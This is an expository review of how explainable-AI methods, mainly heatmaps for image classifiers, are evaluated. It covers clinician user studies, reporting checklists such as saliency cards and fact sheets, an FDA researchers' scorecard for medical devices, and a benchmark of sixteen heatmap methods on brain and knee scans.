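If the standard deviation is 10 points, a study needs about 88 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points at the 5% significance level. With 10 people, it has the same chance only if the difference is about 9 points or more. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 medical-imaging studies, and the median number of clinicians in them was 10.

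Small studies also give each participant a lot of influence over the results. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* relied on six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, and had no formal power calculation. Participants shouldn't know what result the researchers hope to find.

### Why the prediction-only arm is necessary

Testing whether an explanation helps people requires a condition in which they see only the prediction, so that the two effects can be separated. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. Adding the heatmaps therefore raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant, and 31% of the decision changes they prompted were wrong. Without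 the prediction-only condition, the study would have shown only a 6-point gain from predictions and heatmaps together, which could have been mistaken for the effect of the heatmaps.

The review partly makes this mistake itself. It reports that 23 of 34 studies (68%) found a positive effect on clinical decisions, and gives the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example. The share of studies in which the explanation itself helped is therefore probably lower.

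### Why trust and satisfaction are poor outcomes

More trust in a model is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review that recommends appropriate trust over maximum trust. If an explanation makes doctors trust a faulty model more, their scores on a trust questionnaire will rise and look like a success, even though the explanation has done harm.

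People also misjudge how well they understand explanations. In HIVE, participants rated their understanding at 3.8 after the task (3 meant fair and 4 good), but lowered it to 3.5 after seeing their results. Ud Din and colleagues report a similar problem among 27 ophthalmologists, who often overestimated their measured comprehension.

In their review, results varied with the outcome measured. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found a positive effect. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including misclassified cases, and two of those found a positive effect. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* compared predictions alone with predictions plus heatmaps and region scores for diagnosing genetic conditions. Participants found the support useful, but it had little effect on their overall performance.

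### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations keep a faulty model from misleading clinicians. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

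Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only AI predictions and 226 to see image-based explanations as well. All the clinicians first assessed two cases without AI, then six with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. Average accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| Model | Explanation | Change from 73.0%, in percentage points (95% interval) |
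|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | No | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the standard model, most of the 4.4-point gain also appeared without explanations. The intervals for the two gains overlap heavily, so the explanations may have added nothing. With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even 7.2 points would recover less than two thirds of the loss.

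According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Users can therefore fail to act on a fault even when an explanation exposes it.

The Hospitalist reports that the cases without AI always came first, so practice could have affected the changes from baseline. Practice wouldn't explain differences between the two randomised groups, which are the fairest measure of what the explanations added.

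### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

HIVE gave simplified tasks to 950 online participants, in 19 studies of 50 people each. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

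They compared Grad-CAM with three models that have explanations built in. BagNet adds up evidence from small image regions, ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with patches from training images, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. These are the results for photographs of birds:

| Explanation | Judged correct when right | Judged correct when wrong | Chose the correct class when the model was right | Chose the correct class when the model was wrong |
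|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

With Grad-CAM, participants accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. If half the predictions were wrong, their judgments would be correct 52.6% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

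In the Grad-CAM distinction task, only 26.4% of participants' choices were correct when the network was wrong. When asked which class the network had predicted, participants were right 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps gave people some information about the network's choice but almost none about whether it was right. A faithful explanation doesn't necessarily show whether a prediction is right, because a network may be wrong for reasons that look sensible.

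Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, and conclude that explanations create trust. The agreement task can't establish that explanations caused this acceptance, because no group judged predictions without them. Participants may have assumed that the network was usually right. The low accuracy in the distinction task is more informative.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE grouped the image patches by class and hid their activation values, which isn't how many part-prototype models classify an image. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations after the full ProtoTree explanation overwhelmed participants in pilot studies. The results therefore apply to the simplified displays, but a full display that overwhelms people is unlikely to be more useful.

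### Two studies in which explanations helped

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images with an AI's predictions and, at least two weeks later, the same images with both predictions and explanations. The explanations named established signs of melanoma or of a harmless mole and outlined where they appeared. The AI was trained on dermatologists' annotations of such signs.

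Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for melanomas and for moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). The increase is equivalent to just under half an additional image diagnosed correctly per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

The study's main weakness is that doctors always saw the explanations second, so practice could account for some of the gain. People can improve at a task without remembering individual images, so Chanda and colleagues' argument that doctors remember medical images poorly doesn't rule this out. Randomising the order would have resolved the problem.

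Greater agreement with the AI may also have contributed. In the 753 readings used to compare eye movements, dermatologists disagreed with the classifier 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. Following a classifier that is usually right improves average accuracy even if people don't get better at spotting its errors. The classifier was 86.5% accurate on the internal test set, so it would get only about two of 16 images wrong, which is too few to measure over-reliance well for any one dermatologist.

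A subgroup of 25 dermatologists who wore an eye-tracking device improved from 84.0% to 86.3%, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.31). This is weak evidence against a benefit, because even if the true effect were as large as in the full sample, a test with 25 people would detect it less than a third of the time.

Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,302 online participants, who decided whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. They saw either no AI output, the AI's prediction, or the prediction along with the words that had most influenced it, such as "normal" and "clear". The model was a simple text classifier, not a neural network.

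Three people judged each sentence in each condition, and their majority answer counted. Explanations increased the odds of a correct answer by about 54%, after controlling for the accuracy of the prediction. For sentences that the group without AI got wrong but the model got right, accuracy was 76.4% with predictions alone and 88.9% with explanations.

Genc and colleagues' evidence that explanations help overall is more convincing than their claims about when explanations help most. They conclude that explanations help more when people's initial judgment is wrong, because the effect was significant for sentences people first misjudged and not for the others. But the two effects don't differ significantly (p is about 0.26, calculated from the published estimates and standard errors). Genc and colleagues also report that explanations help more when the model is confident, but their regression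 table shows a larger effect when it is not.

### Why results differ

People can benefit from an explanation if it points to evidence they can check. A participant who misread a sentence can look at the highlighted word and see the mistake. A heatmap over a lung shows a doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to work out what the network detected there. This may be why highlighted words helped people without medical training, while image-based explanations didn't keep a biased model from misleading clinicians.

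The form of the explanation also seems to matter. Ud Din and colleagues describe studies of prostate scans in which radiologists rated attributions poorly but responded well to explanations based on clinical concepts. They find the most consistent benefits for explanations that use examples, such as similar cases. The evidence is still thin. The concept study had only seven radiologists, and the largest study of examples used 118 non-experts and measured outcomes such as trust and satisfaction.

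More detailed explanations can make people less accurate or slower. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding tumour locations and further detail to the AI's output lowered diagnostic accuracy. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which a complex graph explanation increased the time people needed by 140%, while ordinary heatmaps didn't change it. A heatmap that is useful to a scientist with time to study it may not help a clinician at a patient's bedside. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that users find highly reassuring.

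Expertise has no consistent effect on how much explanations help. Chanda and colleagues found no relationship between years of experience and benefit, although an earlier study by the same group found that dermatologists who used skin microscopes more often benefited more. Individual habits may matter as much as expertise. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy, first unaided, then with predictions and finally with explanations. Those who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, while the other clinicians' confidence changed little.

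A benefit can disappear under real working conditions. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department where 45 physicians received accurate predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during routine work but didn't change their diagnoses.

### Explanations that help developers but not users

A faithful explanation that doesn't help a clinician decide about one patient can still help developers and auditors, because they make different decisions. A developer can collect explanations for thousands of patients and use them to decide whether to retrain the model. Highlighted bone density didn't help the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, but a developer who saw it highlighted repeatedly would have good reason to investigate before releasing the model. Auditors may need only an accurate answer to a narrow question, such as whether a lending model uses the applicant's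 age.

Showing that an explanation is faithful doesn't prove that it is useful to developers. There is only weak evidence that heatmaps help people find shortcuts they didn't already know about. A direct test would give developers several networks, some with planted faults, and randomly assign each developer to use either heatmaps or a simple table of errors by hospital and patient group. The test would measure how many faults they found, how long they took, and how often they rejected a sound network.

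## General checklists for reporting explanations

Readers of a study usually can't rerun its tests, so they depend on what it reports. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that studies using attributions should report. They offer the list to authors and reviewers as a proposal, not an adopted standard. The items should let another researcher reproduce the attribution, look up the method's mathematical guarantees and known problems, and judge whether it suits the user's question.

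### The ten items

Items 1 to 3 specify the question, items 4 to 7 the method, and items 8 to 10 the evidence. The last column of the table contains Sarpong and Commey's own example, a report on IG for an image classifier. They describe no experiment that produced its numbers, which only illustrate the format.

| Item | What to report | Image-classifier example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and score | Architecture, training data, the number being explained, and whether the attribution covers one input or many | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet; logit of the predicted class |
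| 2. Features and display | The unit, any grouping, and any change to the numbers before plotting | Pixels |
| 3. Reference | The reference input, or the data that supply several of them | Copy of the image, blurred with a standard deviation of 30 pixels |
| 4. Absent features | How the method fills in missing features or alters the input | Values from the single reference |
| 5. Path or sampling | The path and number of steps, or how the method samples combinations of features | Straight line, 200 steps |
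| 6. Axioms | Which mathematical guarantees the method has and lacks | Completeness and five others |
| 7. Approximation | Numerical error, number of samples, random seeds | Error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps |
| 8. Randomisation check | Result of at least one of the two checks by Adebayo and colleagues | Pass, with the weights randomised layer by layer |
| 9. Measured quality | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Insertion area 0.74; max-sensitivity 0.18 at a radius of 0.02 |
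| 10. Known failures | Problems that could affect this method in this setting | Levelled-off gradients; unnatural images along the path |

The axioms in item 6 are properties that a method can be mathematically proven to have. One is completeness, and another is implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. IG has this second property, but Guided Backpropagation doesn't.

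Items 1 to 5 take little effort to report, because the analyst had to choose these settings anyway. Items 8 and 9 require additional tests.

### What the examples leave out

The image-classifier example describes the calculation well enough that a reader who had the network could recompute the attribution of any image. They could not redraw the heatmap, however, because the example omits how to combine the three colour channels and whether to keep the signs.

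The example's evidence is harder to interpret. It reports an insertion area of 0.74 but no results for random orders. That area would be impressive if random orders scored 0.40, but not if they scored 0.72. The example also doesn't state the replacement value. If the test started from a blurred image, that image would match IG's reference, which can favour IG. The area looks like an average probability, although the score in item 1 is the logit.

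The max-sensitivity is also ambiguous, because the example doesn't specify whether the radius of 0.02 limits the overall Euclidean distance or the change in each input number. The usual input for this network, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, contains 150,528 numbers. If the radius limits the overall distance, each number can change by only about 0.00005 on average. If it limits each number separately, each can change by up to 0.02, almost 400 times as much.

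Sarpong and Commey's other example is a credit-risk model made of decision trees, which they explain with TreeSHAP. They report an infidelity of 0.012 but no measure of stability. The text of item 9 requires both faithfulness and stability, while its heading and the summary table use "faithfulness or stability". An appendix lists the items to emphasise for each family of methods, but omits item 9 for path methods such as IG and item 8 for Shapley methods. Authors should report both measures, as the text of item 9 requires, because a stable explanation can still be worthless.

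Infidelity is a squared error, so the example's infidelity of 0.012 corresponds to a typical error of $\sqrt{0.012}$, or about 11 percentage points in the probability of default. An attribution of zero for every feature would predict that the probability never changes, so its infidelity would be the average squared change that the noise causes. If that were 0.010, TreeSHAP would have done worse than attributing zero to every feature.

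Two other entries in the credit example need more detail. The randomisation check uses "random weights", but decision trees have split points and leaf values instead of layers of weights, and the example doesn't state which of these to randomise. The example also reports no sampling error because TreeSHAP is exact, but it is exact only for the 1,000 reference cases used. A different 1,000 would give somewhat different attributions.

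### What the checklist doesn't require

The checklist has no item for class sensitivity. The image classifier in the example chooses among 1,000 classes, but the report would contain the same entries even if the heatmaps hardly changed from class to class.

Sarpong and Commey's checklist has no item for usefulness either, although they write elsewhere in their survey that studies of experts doing real tasks are often the most relevant to decisions. A study needs such evidence if it recommends showing heatmaps to users, but not if it only describes a network. The checklist also doesn't require authors to state who will use the explanation or which claim it should support, so a reader may not know what the "user's question" was.

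Item 8 is too easy to satisfy because it requires only one check. Authors whose method fails when they randomise the weights could report only the result for shuffled labels. Reporting only "pass" also leaves out too much, because IG's result in the weight check depends on whether the heatmaps keep their signs.

The checklist sets no thresholds for any test, which is reasonable because the values depend on the units, the network and the settings. *Unifying VXAI* found that few measures have a clear threshold for a good explanation, and recommends comparing results with those of naive or random explanations. A checklist could require these comparisons without setting a universal threshold.

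### Earlier templates

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposes a much longer list for describing an explanation method. Its 36 items cover what the method can explain (9), how people use it (10), qualities that matter to the person receiving the explanation (11), safety (4) and validation (2). Sokol and Flach avoided the word "standard" because they wanted authors to feel free to complete only the parts they need, and because they feared that enforcing standards would slow research.

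The fact sheets cover some risks that the ten-item checklist doesn't. One is information leakage. For example, a model that classifies each case by its nearest training examples may reveal those examples in its explanations, which is a problem if they are patient records. Another item covers how many explanations someone would need to copy the model or learn to cheat it. Sokol and Flach also recommend marking whether each entry describes the method in theory or a particular program. This distinction matters for LIME, for example, because the standard software adds a second, sign-reversed copy of the coefficients.

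One of their safety items is that retrained models should ideally give similar explanations, but retraining can change which evidence a model uses, and a faithful explanation then has to change too.

*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) proposes a shorter document to help people choose a saliency method. It describes each method by ten attributes, drawn from a review of 33 evaluations and 25 papers that introduced methods. Five attributes describe how the method works: whether repeated runs give the same result, how much depends on the user's settings, how much access to the model it needs, how much computation it takes, and how easy its output is to understand. Three describe its sensitivity to the input, the class and the model. The last two concern perception: whether the heatmap highlights only a few features, and whether its visible patterns match the underlying numbers.

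A saliency card collects published results, which may come from other networks. A Grad-CAM card based on ResNet-50 results would be misleading for EfficientViT-B2, on which the method scored below chance in the pointing game. An analyst can use a card to choose candidate methods, but still has to test them on the network being explained.

Two reviews of evaluation methods can serve as checklists of properties. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define twelve properties, all beginning with "co":

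- Content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (whether people can understand the features).
- Presentation: compactness, composition (the format) and confidence (whether the explanation includes accurate information about uncertainty).
- User: context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with prior knowledge) and controllability.

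They recommend choosing several tests that together cover as many of these properties as possible. Coverage alone is a poor goal because the properties aren't equally important. An incorrect explanation shouldn't get two-thirds of the credit for being compact and coherent.

*Unifying VXAI* reduces the list to seven criteria: parsimony, plausibility, coverage (whether every case gets an explanation), fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. It sorts measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. The catalogue leaves out studies with people, so it does not cover usefulness.

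The table shows which properties each template includes.

| Property | Ten-item checklist | Fact sheets | Saliency cards | Twelve properties | 41-group catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings of the calculation | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Purpose and audience | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Dependence on the model | One randomisation check | No separate item | Yes | Yes | Yes |
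| Class sensitivity | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, under plausibility |
| Faithfulness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plausibility | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Usefulness | No | User study or synthetic test | No | Partly | No |
| Privacy and misuse | No | Yes | No | No | No |

A "yes" for class sensitivity on a checklist doesn't guarantee that the test was suitable. Boggust et al. and Nauta et al. both include the shuffled-label check under this property, but that check compares two networks, not two classes. A report should therefore also directly compare heatmaps for different classes.

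*Unifying VXAI* links contrast between explanations to plausibility, on the grounds that people expect different outputs to have different explanations. But if a network uses different evidence for two classes and the heatmaps are identical, at least one heatmap misdescribes the network, which is a failure of faithfulness regardless of what people expect.

Property names also differ between papers, which can mislead readers. Sokol and Flach call a method "stable" if it gives the same explanation each time for the same input, which Nauta and colleagues call "consistency". Sokol and Flach use "consistent" for similar explanations of similar inputs, which Nauta and colleagues call "continuity". A report that only calls a method "consistent" could mean either property. It's better to describe what changed and how much the attribution changed.

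The ten-item checklist is the best starting point for a study that reports attributions, because it is the only one that covers in detail how they are calculated. It lacks some items on evidence, but the other checklists can supply them. The fact sheets are better for a company about to release an explanation tool, since they cover the audience, privacy and misuse.

### What software can automate

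Sarpong and Commey recommend Quantus, an open-source toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, for the measures in item 9. *Unifying VXAI* counts 27 measures in Quantus. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several kinds of data, lists the toolkit's six groups of measures: faithfulness, robustness (stability), localisation (agreement with a marked area), complexity, randomisation and axiomatic measures.

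*Unifying VXAI* cites an earlier review that found 86 measures in 17 other toolkits. With so many measures available, it is even more important to choose the main one beforehand.

Software can also supply comparison values. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) introduces QGE, a method available in Quantus that uses an explanation's inverse to estimate how the explanation's quality compares with that of other possible explanations. In the three-feature model, IG ranks $x_1$ first and has a deletion area of 1.50. Reversing the ranking raises the area to 2.83, so the original order is much better. If the two areas were almost equal, the ranking would contain little information about the score. Evaluating one reversed ranking takes far less computation than evaluating many random ones, but it doesn't show how much random results vary.

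Even when using a toolkit, the analyst has to decide which claim the study needs to support, choose the score, the replacement values, the class pairs and the size of the noise, and check that the defaults suit the data. Software also has errors, so the analyst should include known good and bad explanations as controls and run them through the same program. The report should name the toolkit, its version and every setting that differs from the default.

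Toolkits could fill in reporting templates. Some of the people Boggust and colleagues interviewed suggested software that would fill in a saliency card using the user's own model and data. The card would then report results for the user's network rather than for other networks.

### Evidence on use and effects

Nauta and colleagues examined how researchers evaluated new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. They searched paper titles at 12 major computer-science conferences and found 312 papers that introduced a method. A third of these offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples. About 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a study with people. Domain experts took part in 23% of the studies with people, or about one in twenty of all the papers.

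Even the papers with a quantitative evaluation measured few properties. Of roughly 180 such papers, 73 measured only one of the twelve, most often coherence. Nauta and colleagues also list which papers used each test, drawing on a slightly larger set of 361. In that list, 62 papers compared explanations with what people expected, 6 tested whether the explanation changed with the class, and 5 randomised the model's weights.

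Those last two numbers somewhat overstate the neglect. Adebayo and colleagues published their checks only in 2018, and neither test suits every kind of explanation in the set. Nauta and colleagues also didn't read appendices, where authors often put additional tests. But these reasons can't fully explain a gap of 62 to 6, which suggests that researchers mostly tested plausibility.

Practice improved over the period, as the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly. The share with user studies stayed at around 20%. The audit counted tests but did not check whether authors reported the settings needed to repeat them. It covered papers that introduced methods, so its figures may not apply to studies that use heatmaps in biology or finance.

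Researchers seem to be using the templates. *EXCODER* (2026), which explains time series classifiers, bases its evaluation on the twelve properties and lists correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence among those it covers. It measures coherence by how well different explanation methods agree. A paper can therefore follow a recognised framework and still rely partly on agreement between methods, which is weak evidence of faithfulness.

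Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people about saliency cards. All eight who had used attribution methods had chosen them for their popularity. With the cards, participants ranked the attributes on the cards by their own needs and picked a suitable method within minutes. Their needs conflicted. A computational biologist wanted heatmaps that highlighted few features, because colleagues had to check long protein sequences by hand, while a developer wanted to see every relevant feature to avoid missing a shortcut.

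The interviews suggest that a structured document helps people choose a method. However, the interviews had no comparison group, four of the nine participants came from the researchers' own professional network, and nobody measured whether the chosen methods worked better. Sokol and Flach note that checklists in surgery prevent simple mistakes, such as leaving an instrument inside a patient. They also argue that a list like theirs could have prevented some of LIME's problems, including its instability. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows that a checklist improves reports about explanations.

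Testing the checklist directly would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign authors to write up the same analysis with or without it, then ask other people to reproduce the heatmaps from the reports. The test would measure how many succeeded and how often they overstated what the heatmaps showed.

### A short model report

For example, a typical report on a network that identifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves might consist of one sentence: "Integrated Gradients heatmaps show that the network focuses on the diseased parts of the leaf." The table gives a fuller report on this imaginary network, with invented numbers, and shows what readers can't learn from the single sentence.

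| Item | Model report | Unknown from the one-line report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Our developers use the heatmaps to decide which parts of a photograph to check for shortcuts." | Who needs the heatmaps, and for what |
| Model and score | "ResNet-50, trained on 20,000 photographs of leaves with eight diseases. We explain the logit of the predicted disease." | Which network; logit or probability |
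| Inputs | "300 randomly chosen test photographs, of which the network misclassified 41." | Whether the authors picked the best examples |
| Features and display | "Pixels. We add the three colour channels, keep the signs and use the same colour scale for every heatmap." | Whether the colours hide evidence against the disease |
| Reference and path | "A blurred copy of the photograph (standard deviation 30 pixels), a straight line and 200 steps. The mean gap is 0.6%, and doubling the steps barely changes the rankings (correlation 0.99)." | What the heatmap compares the leaf with; the numerical error |
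| Dependence on the model | "The rank correlation with the original heatmap is 0.02 with all weights random and 0.15 with only the last layer random. It is 0.77 after faint noise and 0.00 for random heatmaps." | Whether the heatmap reflects anything the network learned |
| Class sensitivity | "In 80 photographs of two equally large leaves with different diseases, 84% of the positive attribution on the leaves falls on the one with the explained disease. Chance is 50%." | Whether another disease would give the same heatmap |
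| Faithfulness | "Compared with random patches of the same size and shape, our ranking lowers the deletion area by 12% of the original logit with the mean colour (95% interval 10 to 14), 8% with a neighbour-based fill (6 to 10) and 3% with shuffled pixels (−1 to 7). We limit our claim to the first two." | Whether the highlighted pixels affect the score |
| Stability | "We photographed 150 leaves twice, seconds apart. For the 143 with the same prediction both times, the median rank correlation is 0.74." | Whether a second photograph would give a similar heatmap |
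| Usefulness | "Not tested. We don't know whether our developers find more shortcuts with the heatmaps than without them." | The same, but without a warning |
| Known limits | "Areas that blurring leaves unchanged get almost no attribution. The results apply only to this network and to similar photographs." | When to distrust the heatmap |

The one-line report also includes a claim that its heatmaps can't establish, since the method might highlight any spot with sharp edges. A more direct test would be to replace the diseased tissue with healthy tissue from the same leaf, replace healthy patches of equal size in the same way as a control, and compare how far the logit falls in each case.

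## Scorecards and requirements in medicine, credit and safety-critical engineering

General templates leave authors to decide what an explanation is for. In medicine, lending and aviation, laws and professional duties partly determine its purpose. A radiologist has to make a decision about a patient, a lender has to tell a rejected applicant why, and an aircraft manufacturer has to show that a system is safe. Each purpose requires different evidence about the explanation.

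### The medical-imaging scorecard

In January 2026, Lago and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), published a framework for evaluating explanations in AI-based medical devices. It presents their own views, not FDA policy, so manufacturers have no obligation to follow it. It is written for the clinicians who use a device, not its developers. The results go on a scorecard, which begins with four descriptive fields:

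| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Overview | Name, type and description of the explanation method, a reference, and the software and its version |
| Context of use | Audience, task and model |
| Limitations and recommendations | Assumptions, known failures, and advice on using the method |
| Validation setting | How the developers designed the validation, including any study with users |

The ten-item checklist didn't include the context of use, which affects what a heatmap means. A classifier's heatmap explains one score for the whole image, while a heatmap for a system that outlines tumours has to explain decisions about individual pixels. Manufacturers should also enter the score, the layer and the display settings, which the paper's account of these fields doesn't mention.

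The second half of the card reports four criteria, in this order:

1. Consistency: similar images get similar explanations, for example when a patient moves slightly.
2. Plausibility: the explanation agrees with experts' annotations.
3. Fidelity, or faithfulness: the explanation matches what the model does.
4. Usefulness: clinicians do the task better or faster with the explanation.

Developers can measure the first three on existing images. The fourth requires a study with medical professionals.

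### Two heatmap methods on synthetic mammograms

Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contain one lesion. They trained a detector on images of fatty breasts with lesions 7 mm in radius, then made the test harder by using 5 mm lesions. They compared Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network and measures the effect on the output, with Eigen CAM, which extracts the dominant pattern from a layer's activations.

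To test consistency, Lago and colleagues lowered the simulated radiation dose and rotated the images. Synthetic images make the dose test possible, because exposing patients to repeated X-rays for it would be unethical. The heatmaps changed noticeably while the detector's accuracy stayed stable, which they see as a weakness of the heatmap methods. They may be right, but stable accuracy doesn't show that the detector treated each image the same way. It could correct ten errors and make ten new ones with no change in accuracy. One of the example rotations is also large, at 50 degrees.

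The plausibility test compared the area around the strongest activation with the lesion's position, and Ablation CAM did significantly better. The lesion's position is known exactly because the images are synthetic, but the detector could still be using something other than the lesion.

The fidelity tests involved randomising layers of the detector and masking the area each heatmap highlighted most. Masking the area highlighted by Ablation CAM reduced the detector's accuracy, while masking Eigen CAM's area had little effect. This is reasonable evidence that Ablation CAM found areas the detector needed.

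The paper's example images are less convincing. In two cases, masking the highlighted area left the prediction unchanged. Lago and colleagues interpret a larger change in the heatmap after masking as a sign of higher fidelity, but the second heatmap explains a different image, the masked one. If the detector gives the same answer without the highlighted area, that area wasn't necessary for the answer, however much the heatmap changes. A better test would compare how much the detector's score falls after masking the highlighted area with how much it falls after masking a random area of the same size.

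Eigen CAM uses only the activations of one layer, so nothing the network computes after that layer can affect its heatmap. Randomising only the later layers would reveal this limitation, because the heatmap would not change.

### Why fidelity should come before plausibility

Lago and colleagues want a method to pass the first three criteria (consistency, plausibility and fidelity) before clinicians evaluate it. In a June 2025 draft, they wrote that explanations that score low on these criteria need not proceed to studies with people. They put plausibility before fidelity because an implausible explanation may offer no meaningful insight, even if it is connected to the model's inner workings.

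Their own example shows the problem with this order. A classifier distinguishes sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the background of the image, and a heatmap correctly highlights that information. The heatmap is faithful but implausible, so developers who screen for plausibility first will reject it without measuring its fidelity. They may then switch to a method that highlights the tumour, even though the classifier still uses the background.

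It is better to measure both and interpret them together:

| Fidelity | Plausibility | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model uses evidence that experts expect | Test usefulness |
| High | Low | The model uses unexpected evidence | Investigate the model |
| Low | High | The method highlights the expected area regardless of the model | Reject the method |
| Low | Low | The method is unsuitable, or the settings are wrong | Fix or replace the method |

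Implausible heatmaps should arguably be kept from clinicians, because a device that diagnoses patients from text in the image background shouldn't reach a user study, whatever its heatmaps look like. But the developers still need the faithful heatmap to find the fault in the classifier. Stopping the evaluation early also saves little, since the first three criteria all use existing images.

Putting consistency first can cause the same mistake, because a faithful heatmap has to change if a lower dose makes the detector rely on a different area.

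The framework sets no pass marks and leaves developers to justify thresholds for each application. A universal threshold would make little sense because the same position error reduces the overlap (IoU) more for small boxes. If a heatmap's box is the same size as the annotated box but 3 pixels too far right and 3 too low, the IoU is 0.32 for boxes of 10×10 pixels and 0.89 for boxes of 100×100 pixels. But a method can't "pass" a stage without a threshold, so the manufacturer should set the thresholds beforehand, using results from random heatmaps and repeated scans as a guide.

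### Sixteen heatmap methods on two clinical tasks

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the opposite order, in which a method has to be truthful before its plausibility counts. The five criteria are understandability, clinical relevance, truthfulness (faithfulness), informative plausibility and computing time. The guidelines also define plausibility differently, requiring an explanation to look reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when it is wrong, so that a doctor can use it to spot errors.

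Lago and colleagues object that these guidelines burden manufacturers and regulators by involving a human in most measurements, but this overstates the difference between the two approaches. Jin and colleagues asked clinicians about the first two criteria and calculated the other three. Both groups' plausibility measures need annotated scans. In Jin and colleagues' study, physicians had already outlined the brain tumours in a public dataset, and Jin, who has a medical degree, drew boxes on the knee scans.

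They tested 16 methods on networks that grade brain tumours called gliomas from MRI scans, and 12 of them on networks that detect torn cartilage in the knee. For each task they trained five networks with different random seeds. The main truthfulness test removed the highest-ranked parts of the scans first and measured how much faster performance fell than with a shuffled heatmap. A result of 0 means the heatmap did no better than the shuffled one.

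A second test used artificial tumours whose shape determined the label. In one type of scan, T1C, the shape always matched the label, and in another, FLAIR, it matched 70% of the time. To check what the network had learned, Jin and colleagues made the two scans conflict, and the network followed T1C 99% of the time. The table gives results for seven methods. Higher values are better for every measure except time.

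| Method | Removal, brain | Removal, knee | Artificial tumours | Seconds per brain heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 2 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 449 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 2,205 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 14 |
| Occlusion | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 1,713 |
| IG | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.22 | 67 |
| Gradient | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.19 | 2 |

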